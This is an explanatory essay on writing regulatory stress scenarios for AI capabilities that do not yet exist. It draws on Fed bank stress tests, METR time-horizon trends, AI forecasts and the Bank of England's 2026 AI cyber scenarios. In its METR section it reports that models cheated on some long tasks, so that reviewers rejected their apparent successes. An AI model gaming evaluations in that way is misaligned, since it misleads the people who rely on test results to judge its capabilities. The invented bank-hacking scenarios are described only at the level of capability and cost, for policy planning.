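# Writing regulatory stress scenarios for AI capabilities that do not yet exist

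## What a regulatory stress scenario is and what it is not

A regulatory stress scenario is a hypothetical, severe course of events that a regulator prescribes to judge whether firms are ready for it. Bank regulators in the United States have used such scenarios since 2009 to decide how large a cushion against losses the biggest banks need. The method is attractive for artificial intelligence (AI) because safeguards against a new capability may take longer to build than the capability takes to become dangerous. A rule based on what today's AI models can do does not require those safeguards until the capability has appeared.

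Suppose a rule requires a company to protect a model against theft once the model passes a certain test of hacking skill. Installing the protection takes eighteen months, but the company's models become capable of serious harm six months after the test. The company could comply fully with the rule and still have a dangerous, poorly protected model for a year. A regulator could have prevented this by telling the company, a year before the model passed the test, to assume it already had a dangerous model and prepare the protection. It is far from obvious that anyone can write that instruction well enough to base a legal duty on it when the capability does not exist yet.

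Bank regulators faced a milder version of the same problem. Their standard rules give each type of asset a fixed risk weight based on losses in some past period, as Tarullo explains in *Reconsidering the Regulatory Uses of Stress Testing* (2024). A nationwide fall in house prices may cause mortgage losses unlike any in that period. In a stress test, the regulator starts with the fall in prices and estimates the losses that would follow.

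### The four parts of a bank stress test

The regulator first writes a scenario. A transmission model then turns the scenario into losses at each bank. These losses give a projected result, usually the bank's capital ratio, which the regulator compares with a pass mark. Capital is, roughly, the money a bank's owners have at stake, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The capital ratio is this capital divided by the bank's assets, weighted for risk.

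The Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, ran its latest stress test in 2026. The Fed's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* (2026) describes a scenario in which investors abruptly lose their appetite for risk. Share prices fall about 58 percent in three quarters. Unemployment climbs from 4.5 percent to 10 percent by the third quarter of 2027, while house prices drop 30 percent and commercial property prices 39 percent. The scenario gives values for 28 variables in every quarter from early 2026 to early 2029. The Fed also publishes a baseline, the expected course of events, which follows the average projections of professional forecasters. Banks with large trading operations face an extra market shock, and some must also absorb the default of their largest trading partner.

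The scenario does not describe any particular bank. To estimate its effect on each bank, the Fed runs the scenario through its own models, using data that the bank reports about its finances and risks (Federal Reserve, *Background*, 2026). These data can be very detailed. For mortgages in the first US test, they included the type of loan, its size relative to the value of the house, the borrower's credit score and the year of the loan, according to *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009) by Bernanke, the Fed's chairman at the time. Two banks with the same amount of mortgages can therefore lose very different amounts from the same fall in house prices. *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (Federal Reserve, 2026) attributes the variation in banks' results to such differences in their business, assets and income.

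The Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would lose more than $708 billion, including about $200 billion on credit cards, and that their combined capital ratio would fall by 1.6 percentage points from 12.8 percent. In the Federal Reserve's *Additional Bank-Specific Results*, American Express's main ratio starts at 10.5 percent, falls to a low of 9.7 and ends at 12.8. The low point matters more than the final ratio, because the ratio's recovery from a severe recession depends partly on the Fed's assumption that banks pay no dividends on common shares.

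All 32 banks passed by staying above their minimum requirement. Since 2020 the Fed has also used the projected fall in the ratio to help set a capital requirement for each bank, though it is keeping those requirements unchanged until 2027. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*, Fed governor Barr (2025) includes two more elements, the publication of each bank's results and a qualitative judgement of how well each bank plans its capital. These make a test much more credible, but a test without them would still be a stress test.

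### From emergency measure to yearly routine

Before the financial crisis of 2007–2009, banks were running stress tests on their trading portfolios, and the International Monetary Fund had begun to use a form of them on whole countries. Supervisory stress tests, in which a regulator tests many banks at once and acts on the results, took hold in the United States in February 2009. Investors could not tell how much the largest banks stood to lose on mortgages, and Barr, who was then at the Treasury, recalls that they assumed the worst. The Fed and other regulators put the 19 largest bank holding companies through the Supervisory Capital Assessment Program, which took more than 150 examiners and analysts ten weeks.

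Each bank first estimated its own losses over two years under a baseline and under a deeper recession. The examiners then reviewed the estimates, corrected the optimistic ones and checked them against independent models. They concluded that the 19 banks could lose another $600 billion in 2009 and 2010 if the deeper recession came. That implied a loss rate of 9.1 percent on loans, which Bernanke noted was worse than in any two-year period since 1920, including the Depression. The regulators set the pass mark at capital of 6 percent of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2010, with common equity, the most loss-absorbing kind, at 4 percent.

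Ten of the 19 fell short by a total of $185 billion. They had already covered $110 billion of that, mostly by raising capital or contracting to raise it, and had six months to raise the remaining $75 billion. Nine raised what they needed in private markets, and the tenth, the car-loan company GMAC, took government money.

Bank shares recovered after the results came out, and the test got much of the credit. But Barr thinks the public money behind it also played a big role, because a bank that came up short could turn to that money for capital. Presumably this also made it easier for the regulators to announce a shortfall without causing the panic they were trying to stop.

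The Fed described the 2009 cushion as a one-time measure, but the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, the main US banking law to come out of the crisis, required yearly tests of large banks. The Act left open what should happen to a bank that did badly. According to Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation at the Fed from 2009 to 2017, the Fed decided this itself. By 2012, a bank whose projected capital fell below any minimum in any quarter could expect the Fed to object to its plans to pay out money to shareholders. The Fed also came to rely on its own models for most of the loss estimates, whereas in 2009 it had started from the banks' figures. Some of the smaller banks in the group now take the test only every other year.

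Large banks' common equity ratios have risen from roughly 5 percent after the crisis to 12 percent or more. Barr says the stress test contributed directly to this, which is plausible, but other requirements for large banks tightened in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the rise came from the test. The test is still changing. On September 30, 2026, the Fed's board voted 6–1 to seek public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average results over two years, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

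### Forecasts, thresholds, evaluations and red teams

The Fed's rule defines these scenarios in law. I use the version in force in August 2026, *Supervisory Stress Test Requirements for Certain U.S. Banking Organizations With $100 Billion*, from the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. It defines a scenario as a set of conditions affecting the economy or a bank's finances that the Fed considers appropriate for the test. A baseline scenario reflects "the consensus views of the economic and financial outlook". A severely adverse scenario has conditions that are, overall, "significantly more severe" than the baseline.

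These definitions do not mention probability. A stress scenario must have severity, meaning distance from the baseline in the direction of harm. It also needs some plausibility, since a bank learns little from preparing for an incoherent scenario. But the Fed can prescribe 10 percent unemployment without saying how likely that is.

In discussions of AI, people easily confuse a stress scenario with several other things. Imagine an AI system that can break into several hundred banks in the same week without human help. Here is how the same capability might turn up in five different kinds of document, all of them made up for the purpose:

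| Instrument | What someone might write |
|---|---|
| Forecast | There is a 20 percent chance that such a system exists by the end of 2028. |
| Capability threshold | If one of our models can do this, we will not release it until we have stronger safeguards. |
| Evaluation | We set our newest model loose on a practice network, and it got into three machines out of ten. |
| Red-team test | We spent two weeks trying to trick our newest model into helping with a break-in, and managed it four times. |
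| Stress scenario | Assume that criminals have had such a system since March 1. Show which services you can keep running and how soon you can restore the rest. |

Confusing a stress scenario with a forecast causes the most trouble. If unemployment turns out to be 4.6 percent, a forecaster who predicted 10 percent has made a mistake, but the Fed has not made one by using 10 percent in a stress scenario. Bernanke called the 2009 stress test a "what-if" exercise and said it was not a forecast of expected outcomes. The Federal Reserve gives the same warning about its 2026 scenarios, even the baseline, which it takes from outside forecasters.

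Because a stress scenario is not a forecast, a regulator could prescribe a sudden jump in AI capability without taking sides between people who expect one next year and people who expect none for decades. But a company that has to spend heavily on preparing for one imagined event will want to know why the regulator chose that event over many others, and saying that the scenario is not a forecast does not explain the choice.

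A capability threshold describes a level of AI ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. It has no effect until somebody observes a model at or near that level. A stress scenario gives dates for an event that nobody has observed, and the firm has to show now that it is ready. A regulator could combine the two by writing a scenario in which a developer's model crosses a threshold in March, six months ahead of plan, and asking what the developer would have in place on that day.

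An evaluation measures what an existing model can do, so it is not an alternative to a stress scenario. Its nearest counterpart in banking is the balance-sheet data that banks give the Fed, which describes their position before anything goes wrong. A developer could have excellent evaluations of its current models and no idea how it would cope with the next one, just as a bank can know every loan on its books without knowing how those loans would fare in a slump.

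"Stress testing" has several meanings. AI developers often use the term for red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack an existing model, often with deceptive requests, to find out where its safeguards fail. In banking, the Bank of England's *Stress testing* covers tests of financial resilience, tests of how firms cope with disruptions such as cyber attacks, and system-wide exploratory scenarios under one heading. A regulator runs an exploratory scenario to learn about risks, with no requirement attached to the result. The Fed has also run some exploratory scenarios, including one with stagflation, but did not use them to set capital requirements.

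People have looked to bank stress tests for lessons about AI since at least 2023, when a case study reviewed the American, European and British tests as part of a wider effort to collect precedents for AI regulation. It concluded that regulators should keep the details of AI evaluations secret, so that developers cannot build models to pass them, and should worry about who pays the evaluator. Before 2008, the banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated those securities, and the ratings were far too high. An AI company that pays its own auditors could pressure them in the same way.

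The case study also drew political and institutional lessons from banking. Good legislation would probably come only after a crisis, as it had in banking. Safety practices that AI companies adopt voluntarily could well become law, because bank regulators had built their tests on methods that banks already used. Central banks' independence had mattered a great deal because it let them move fast in the crisis and resist lobbying. The case study also acknowledged that it is hard to show that stress tests prevent crises, because crises are rare.

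The Fed's decision in September 2026 to publish its models and scenarios for comment goes against these lessons' advice on secrecy, but the point about paying the evaluator still looks sound. The lessons cover who should run a test and under what conditions, but not the scenario itself, which is the harder part for AI.

### Developers and exposed firms

Two kinds of firm could have to respond to an AI stress scenario. A developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models. An exposed firm is a company, such as a bank, hospital or power company, that could be harmed by AI capabilities outside its control.

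The bank stress-testing method carries over fairly well to an exposed firm. A wave of AI-driven break-ins reaches a bank from outside, just as a recession does. The bank did not cause it and cannot stop it, but it can prepare, and a regulator can assess those preparations. Someone still has to build a transmission model that estimates how many hours of payments a particular bank would lose if criminals had a given AI system, and that may be very hard.

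Stress scenarios work differently for AI developers than for banks, because a developer helps create the event in its own scenario. It decides, at least in part, whether a model with dangerous abilities will exist, when training starts and who gets access, whereas no bank decides whether unemployment will reach 10 percent. The developer will also usually know more than the regulator about how close the event is, and may already be planning to build the model that the regulator treats as hypothetical.

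Banks as a group helped bring on the recession of 2008 through bad lending, and as Bernanke described it, a weak economy and weak banks then weakened each other further. But a single bank can still treat a recession as an outside event. The Fed does the same in its stress test, and Tarullo lists second-order effects among the things its model leaves out. By contrast, a single leading AI developer's own decisions could be enough to cause or delay the event in the scenario.

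Bank stress tests and AI scenarios differ in what counts as a good answer. Since 2014 the Fed has not let banks pass the test by promising to shrink their balance sheets under stress. This rule is sound because a recession would get worse if every bank cut its lending, and the test is meant to keep banks lending. Asked a comparable question, a developer would naturally reply "we would stop training the model" or "we would not release it", which may be the best answer for the public. A regulator who copied the banking rule would reject that answer, but a regulator who accepted it would need some reason to believe that the company would really stop, with a rival perhaps a few months behind.

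A developer doesn't cause every event in its scenario. A foreign intelligence service could steal its model, or a competitor could reach a dangerous capability first. For these events, the developer's position is much closer to a bank's, and the bank method fits better.

Two more differences affect both kinds of firm. The first is the lack of an all-purpose cushion like bank capital. Banks hold capital "to guard against uncertainty", according to the Federal Reserve's *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (2009), and the same dollar can absorb a loss on credit cards or office buildings. The Fed can therefore test banks against one kind of recession and still leave them better prepared for another. Capital does not cover everything; the 2009 test, for example, left out the danger of a bank running short of cash. But AI safeguards are far more specific, and better security around a model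 does not stop it from misleading its own users.

The other difference is that there are no past AI catastrophes to calibrate on. In 2009 supervisors estimated losses from how loans had behaved in earlier downturns, and they could check their estimates against nine decades of bank records. Even in finance, stress tests do worse when there is little historical data. The American Action Forum's *The Evolution of Bank Stress Testing and the Significance of Opening Scenarios* lists cyber events and novel financial products among the risks that the tests still handle badly, because the models depend on data that does not exist for those risks. There is even less history to draw on for an AI capability that nobody has built yet.

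## What can be said about an AI capability before it exists

A regulator in 2026 can describe what an AI system of 2029 might do, even though nobody yet knows how developers will build it. People already break into banks, for example, so a regulator can imagine a machine that does the same more cheaply and more often. It is harder to say when the machine might arrive and who would have it. For that, a scenario writer has to rely on trends and forecasts of very mixed quality.

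### Describing the job

A functional description says what task a system does, how reliably, at what cost, in whose hands, how soon and against which defences. For the AI system that breaks into several hundred banks in a week, it might look like this, with invented figures:

| Question | Answer in the scenario |
|---|---|
| What task? | Get into a bank's payment system from the internet and halt payments for a day |
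| How reliably? | One attempt in ten succeeds |
| At what cost? | $500 an attempt |
| By whom? | Criminal groups with no expert hackers |
| How soon? | March 1, 2028, a year after a developer first has such a system |
| Against which defences? | Those of a typical mid-sized bank at the end of 2027 |

With these figures, criminals who attacked 4,000 banks would get into about 400 of them for $2 million. At $500,000 an attempt, the same campaign would cost $2 billion, and only a few governments could consider it. A one-in-ten success rate is good enough for a thief, who can move on to the next bank, but far too low for a bank to let an AI system run its payments. The row on defences is the easiest to forget. Banks may use similar AI to find and repair their own weaknesses, so "can break into a bank" means little without a description of how well protected the bank is.

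AI developers already describe future systems in this way. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an automated "research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes such an intern as a system that does clearly specified research jobs under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By its own measurements, OpenAI has reached the goal.

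The definition gives no success rate, however. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's published data on its internal research work to examine how long a task its AI could complete 80 percent of the time. The figures imply about twelve minutes. A system with that result could still meet the definition, since it may finish some jobs that take days and fail at many short ones. But if a regulator wrote "research intern" into a scenario without a success rate, firms would have to guess whether to prepare for a system that completes days-long jobs reliably or one that does so only sometimes.

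Naming a model, as in "assume that criminals obtain GPT-6.2 Astra", is the first of three shorter but worse ways to describe a capability. A scenario about one company's product would leave out the other models that soon catch up with it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier.

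A benchmark score is more general, but it is hard to tell what a score means outside the test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike the Celsius scale. Going from 80 to 85 percent on a test might mean a trivial improvement or a huge one. High scores also don't guarantee useful work. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tried six models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the top two models on Epoch's own capability index.

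The third is training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Some laws use it partly because a developer knows the figure in advance. But what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do keeps changing. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied the developer Anthropic for eleven weeks and estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined test score. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR also concluded that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. The public version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits the evidence for that conclusion and discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

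### METR's time horizon

To extrapolate a trend, a forecaster needs a measure that applies to weak and strong models alike. The best known is METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model completes half the time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It gives each model six attempts at every task and then fits a curve, which can be written as

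p = 1 / (1 + (L/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, L is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and b sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When L equals h, p is one half. METR also reports a shorter horizon, at which p is 80 percent.

The term "time horizon" causes a lot of confusion. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the model usually finishes several times faster. The model also doesn't have an even chance of success at every two-hour task. On tasks near its horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire, because someone who knew the project would be quicker. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the measure suits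 a scenario about hacking better than one about biological weapons.

METR first published the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days using a new set of tasks and 165.3 days using the old set. By October, METR's estimate was about 129 days (95 percent confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

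A measure that doubles every d months grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. In a year, it grows 8-fold if the doubling time is four months, which is close to METR's current estimate, and 64-fold if the doubling time is two months. A two-month doubling time is far outside METR's error range, so it represents a sharp acceleration.

| Doubling time | Growth in 12 months | In 18 months | In 24 months |
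|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 5.9-fold | 11-fold |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 23-fold | 64-fold |
| 2 months | 64-fold | 512-fold | 4,096-fold |

A developer that starts work today on a safeguard with a lead time of eighteen months (the middle column) is preparing for models with 23 times today's time horizon, or 512 times if progress speeds up that much. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. METR's confidence interval is consistent with growth of 5 to 11 times in one year and about 25 to 130 times in two.

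A scenario writer can also use the formula to estimate when a capability will arrive. Suppose a criminal operation needs a system that can handle tasks that take a person 160 hours, about a month of work, and the best models today can handle 16-hour tasks. Task length would have to grow 10-fold, or 3.3 doublings. That would take a little over thirteen months if it doubles every four months, and under seven months if it doubles every two.

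A forecast made in March 2025 from the seven-month doubling time would have been too low. The best models then had a horizon of around 50 minutes, so the forecast for a year later would have been about 2 hours 45 minutes. METR's current figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which it added to its chart in February 2026, is about 12 hours. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, and the original paper included a warning that progress might have sped up in 2024, but the error is still large for a forecast only one year ahead.

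The estimate of the doubling time is more reliable than the estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, allowed for METR's uncertainty about how long people take over each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A scenario writer can probably tolerate an error of that kind, because at the current pace it would move the whole schedule about five months earlier or later without changing the doubling time.

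Equal growth in a model's time horizon does not mean equal growth in its capability or danger. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 models without METR's assumption that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are 10-fold increases. An 8-fold longer horizon also does not make a model eight times as dangerous, because danger depends on what somebody can do with tasks of that length.

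METR is also running out of tasks that are hard enough, and regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks it was using in mid-2026. On tasks longer than eight hours, Metavert notes, reviewers judged at least 16 percent of the apparent successes illegitimate because the models had found ways to cheat. As models solve more of the tasks, the results also depend more on the statistical methods. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake and said that correcting it had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent.

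METR tried to deal with this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks in its November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Progress on tasks that a computer can check remained exponential, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, for example, its staff found none of the designs useful.

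### Indices and written futures

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. It can cover more abilities than a single test and stays usable when one test becomes too easy, but it has no natural unit. In METR's study of Anthropic, the combined score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards. METR gave a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the speed-up factor. When it changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the questions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

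Some analysts convert index scores into time horizons for models that METR has not measured, and Naam tested these conversions against company data. At 80 percent success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's research work and 41 times as long as in Google's. Critics have replied that the index may be the wrong one to use, that some of the companies' tasks may be impossible, and that Anthropic may be far ahead. They may be right, but even a gap one-fifth as large would matter to a bank estimating what criminals could do.

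The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has started to look for other measures too. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge that nobody knows which time horizon, if any, would let a company do without human programmers. They now prefer to track uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work, and they estimate how fast uplift minus one doubles. If AI makes programmers 1.5 times as fast, the excess is 0.5, and one doubling makes them twice as fast as they would be without AI. Uplift is closer to a functional description than a test score is, but the group warns that programmers' own reports of their speed may be too optimistic.

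The same group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a narrative scenario, or story of how events might unfold. It describes AI progress period by period from 2025 through 2027, with many numbers and two endings. The group used trend extrapolations, war games and expert feedback, and aimed for predictive accuracy. *AI 2027* is therefore closer to a forecast than to a stress scenario, although the group considered 2027 only the single most likely year, and their median dates were somewhat later.

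AI 2027 can be checked because it contains so many numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that progress on the quantitative measures had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most qualitative predictions were on schedule. The result depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent. Their preliminary figure in July 2026 was also 75 percent. Both graders were among the original forecasters. Naam is much harsher, and calculates that the scenario overstated the length of task that AI could handle inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100.

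*AI 2027* still has a respectable record for such a specific story, but it is more useful to a scenario writer for showing how events are connected. It links the speed of AI research to other things, such as what rivals do, which a trend line for the time horizon cannot do.

Governments have mostly preferred sets of short scenarios. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), an OECD working paper published in February 2026, describes four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from a stall to an acceleration. It does not represent the OECD's official view. The scenarios draw on expert opinion and the OECD's own trial indicators of AI capability, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* has five scenarios, grouped by whether progress has slowed, continued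 or taken off by 2030.

Nobody can grade these sets yet, and they will be harder to grade than *AI 2027* because a set that runs from stalled to accelerated progress covers nearly everything that could happen. Such sets are meant to cover that range, so a regulator cannot use one alone to decide which trajectory a firm should prepare for.

### How far apart the forecasters are

When there is no trend to extrapolate, the remaining method is expert elicitation, which means asking well-informed people for their probabilities. They can consider factors that charts leave out. But many of them look at the same evidence, so one new finding can shift a whole group's estimates at once.

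The AI Futures Project had been moving its forecasts earlier since its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, its most bullish forecaster, still gave only even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The group defines this capability by function, as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. By November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

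The main reason was METR's study of Anthropic. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, and the forecasters inferred that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their own model. A regulator who relied on that August forecast would have treated as very unlikely a speed-up that the forecasters soon considered the best reading of the evidence.

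They could still be wrong about it. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and outsiders cannot examine the redacted evidence. The group's own methods also give different dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Its full model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027, while extrapolating programmers' self-reported uplift gives mid-2028.

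Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a much longer wait. In a debate with Kokotajlo that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. They disagree mainly about whether AI can improve itself quickly without more hardware. Better AI might find ways to get more out of a fixed stock of chips and data, then use the gains to find still more. If this loop runs for long enough, ten years of progress might take six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect that, and gives it a 10 to 20 percent chance over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*).

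For a regulator, the two men disagree less than their dates suggest. The dates refer to different events, full automation in 2040 and a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and their probabilities for the fast path differ only by a factor of about three to five. Both agreed that even the lower probability is high enough to require a plan. Bank regulators routinely prepare for events they consider less than 10 percent likely over three years. How far out in the range to set a scenario is a question of severity, but even a regulator who agreed entirely with Erdil could justify using a two-month doubling time.

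### When other people get it

Most of these forecasts estimate when the first system will have a given capability. That system will probably belong to a leading developer and may be expensive to run. A developer writing a scenario about its own models needs this date, but a bank needs the date when criminals can use such a system, which also depends on cost and access.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. Suppose that the bank-breaking system cost its developer $6,500 an attempt in March 2027. At that rate, an attempt would cost $500 a year later, the figure in the table, and a campaign against 4,000 banks would cost $2 million instead of $26 million. Many more people could then afford to use the system, even if it had become no better at breaking into banks.

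The rate at which costs fall varies a lot from task to task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics benchmark and only 3.23 on another. At those rates, the price in the example would be $265 or about $2,000 after a year. A crime is also much more complex than a benchmark question. Criminals have to move stolen money and avoid the police, and cheaper AI may not reduce the cost of either by much.

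Criminals who can afford a system may still be unable to use it, because its developer may refuse to release it or may monitor how customers use it. They could instead wait for an open model, which anyone can download and run unsupervised. If Epoch's finding about consumer hardware also applied to hacking, they would wait a year or less, although this is not a safe assumption. A scenario for exposed firms therefore needs a separate date for when criminals gain access, and it should state the gap between the first system and that date, which theft could reduce to zero.

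### Specifying what nobody has seen

People usually defend scenarios about unseen capabilities against the charge of guesswork by saying that a scenario, unlike a forecast, only has to be possible. The UK government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* likewise warns that its scenarios "are not predictions". The think tank CFG says in *The future of AI* that it chose its scenarios partly for their variety, so that policymakers could test a plan against very different futures.

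A regulator can write a functional description of an AI capability before it exists, and can check whether the description is coherent without knowing whether it will come true. For example, if each attempted attack in a scenario costs $5 million, the attackers can't be petty criminals. If the system has been on public sale for a year, the banks have presumably been using it too, so the scenario can't leave their defences at last year's level. Firms and outside experts can find inconsistencies like these before the regulator asks anyone to spend money.

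It is harder to judge whether a scenario is coherent when abilities arrive in an unfamiliar order. METR's November results suggest that AI can be excellent at long programming tasks and useless at deciding what is worth testing. Human jobs may therefore be a bad guide to AI, but people tend to describe AI in terms of them and assume that a system that can do the hard parts of a job can also do the easy parts. A scenario that assumes a complete automated hacker may combine skills that arrive years apart. It may also omit an ability that no human has, because nobody thought to include it.

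Describing narrower tasks helps with the first problem. For example, instead of an automated hacker, the scenario could assume a system that finds unknown flaws in banking software but needs a person to choose the targets. Using several scenarios helps a little with the second. Neither answers the sceptic's best point, which is that money spent on preparation may be wasted. AI safeguards are so specific that a firm can prepare well for a coherent scenario and get almost no benefit when a different capability arrives.

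## Scenarios already written for events without precedent

Regulators have written scenarios for events with little or no history, despite the risk that firms will prepare for the wrong thing. The Bank of England plans to test financial firms in 2027 against frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. For years, the US Treasury has asked insurers what hypothetical terrorist attacks would cost them, and central banks have written climate scenarios spanning thirty years or more.

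### A complaint from Parliament

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the UK's financial authorities, accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. The committee wanted the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's other main financial regulator, to run AI-specific stress tests so that firms would be ready for a market shock set off by AI.

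On April 1, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, rejected the accusation in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* but agreed that stress tests and scenarios were valuable. Breeden thought the uncertainty about future AI made scenarios particularly useful.

The Bank was already working through economic and market outcomes that AI might cause, so that its stress tests would cover them. It was also preparing AI scenarios for its tests of cyber and operational resilience, and using simulations to study whether AI trading agents might all behave alike. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had already published two scenarios in which attackers use new AI technologies, for firms to use in their own exercises.

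The matter soon became more urgent, because Anthropic's Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws better than any earlier model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 followed. By July the Bank had written its own scenarios.

### Three futures for hacking

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, set out three "indicative scenarios" in the *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026). The committee started from what existing models could do. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests AI models, had found that recent models could complete both of its harder simulated attacks on small company networks. No earlier model had completed either. But nobody was defending those networks, so the result does not show that a model could break into a well-protected bank. The Bank warned firms not to assume that this limit would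 last.

The scenarios vary in how much better AI gets at hacking, how soon criminals can use it, and how quickly firms learn to find and fix their own weaknesses.

| | AI's hacking ability | Criminals' access | Firms' defences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best case | No rapid gains | Spreads slowly | Adapt fast enough | The backlog of unfixed weaknesses stays stable, but constant repairs strain firms |
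| Middle case | Improves, but still no reliable, fully autonomous attacks on well-defended targets | Not specified | Large firms adapt, many smaller ones lag | Trouble at a shared supplier hits several firms at once |
| Worst case | Improves rapidly | Comes quickly, through leaks or open models | Adapt too slowly | The backlog rises sharply, and a system-wide incident becomes more likely |

Even in the best-case scenario, AI can disrupt banks without anyone attacking them. By May 22, Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in open-source software and had disclosed 1,596 of them to the software's maintainers. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. A bank has to check which flaws affect it, test each fix and install it on a live system, and a rushed fix can cause an outage. This part of the scenarios extrapolates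 from a surge in discovered flaws and fixes that had already begun, while a reliable autonomous attack on a defended bank has no precedent.

A bank would struggle to calculate anything from these scenarios because they give no success rate, cost per attack or date. The nearest thing to a date is the Bank's estimate that open models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If on March 1 a developer first had a system that could successfully attack a bank, criminals might be able to download an equivalent between July and November. An open model could be dangerous sooner, since it may become good enough for crime before it fully catches up.

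This vagueness did little harm for the Bank's purpose, because the committee was working out how events might unfold and did not ask firms to submit anything. Turning the worst case into a stress test would take more than filling in the numbers, however. The scenario already assumes that firms adapt too slowly, so the outcome would be decided before any firm took the test. A usable version could specify the AI system, the date when criminals get it and the condition of shared suppliers, and leave each firm to show how fast it can repair its own systems.

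The three scenarios also leave out some combinations of good and bad outcomes. Each of the three factors could go well or badly, which makes eight combinations, and in the worst case all three go badly. A small bank with old software would also have a bad year if AI stopped improving but criminals everywhere got today's best models, and none of the three scenarios clearly covers that case.

The scenarios came with advice to firms. Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, wrote to the Treasury Committee on July 9 that frontier AI raises the standard for what counts as a "severe but plausible" scenario. UK firms already use such scenarios to plan for disruption, so the Bank can ask more of them by changing what it regards as plausible, without writing a new rule.

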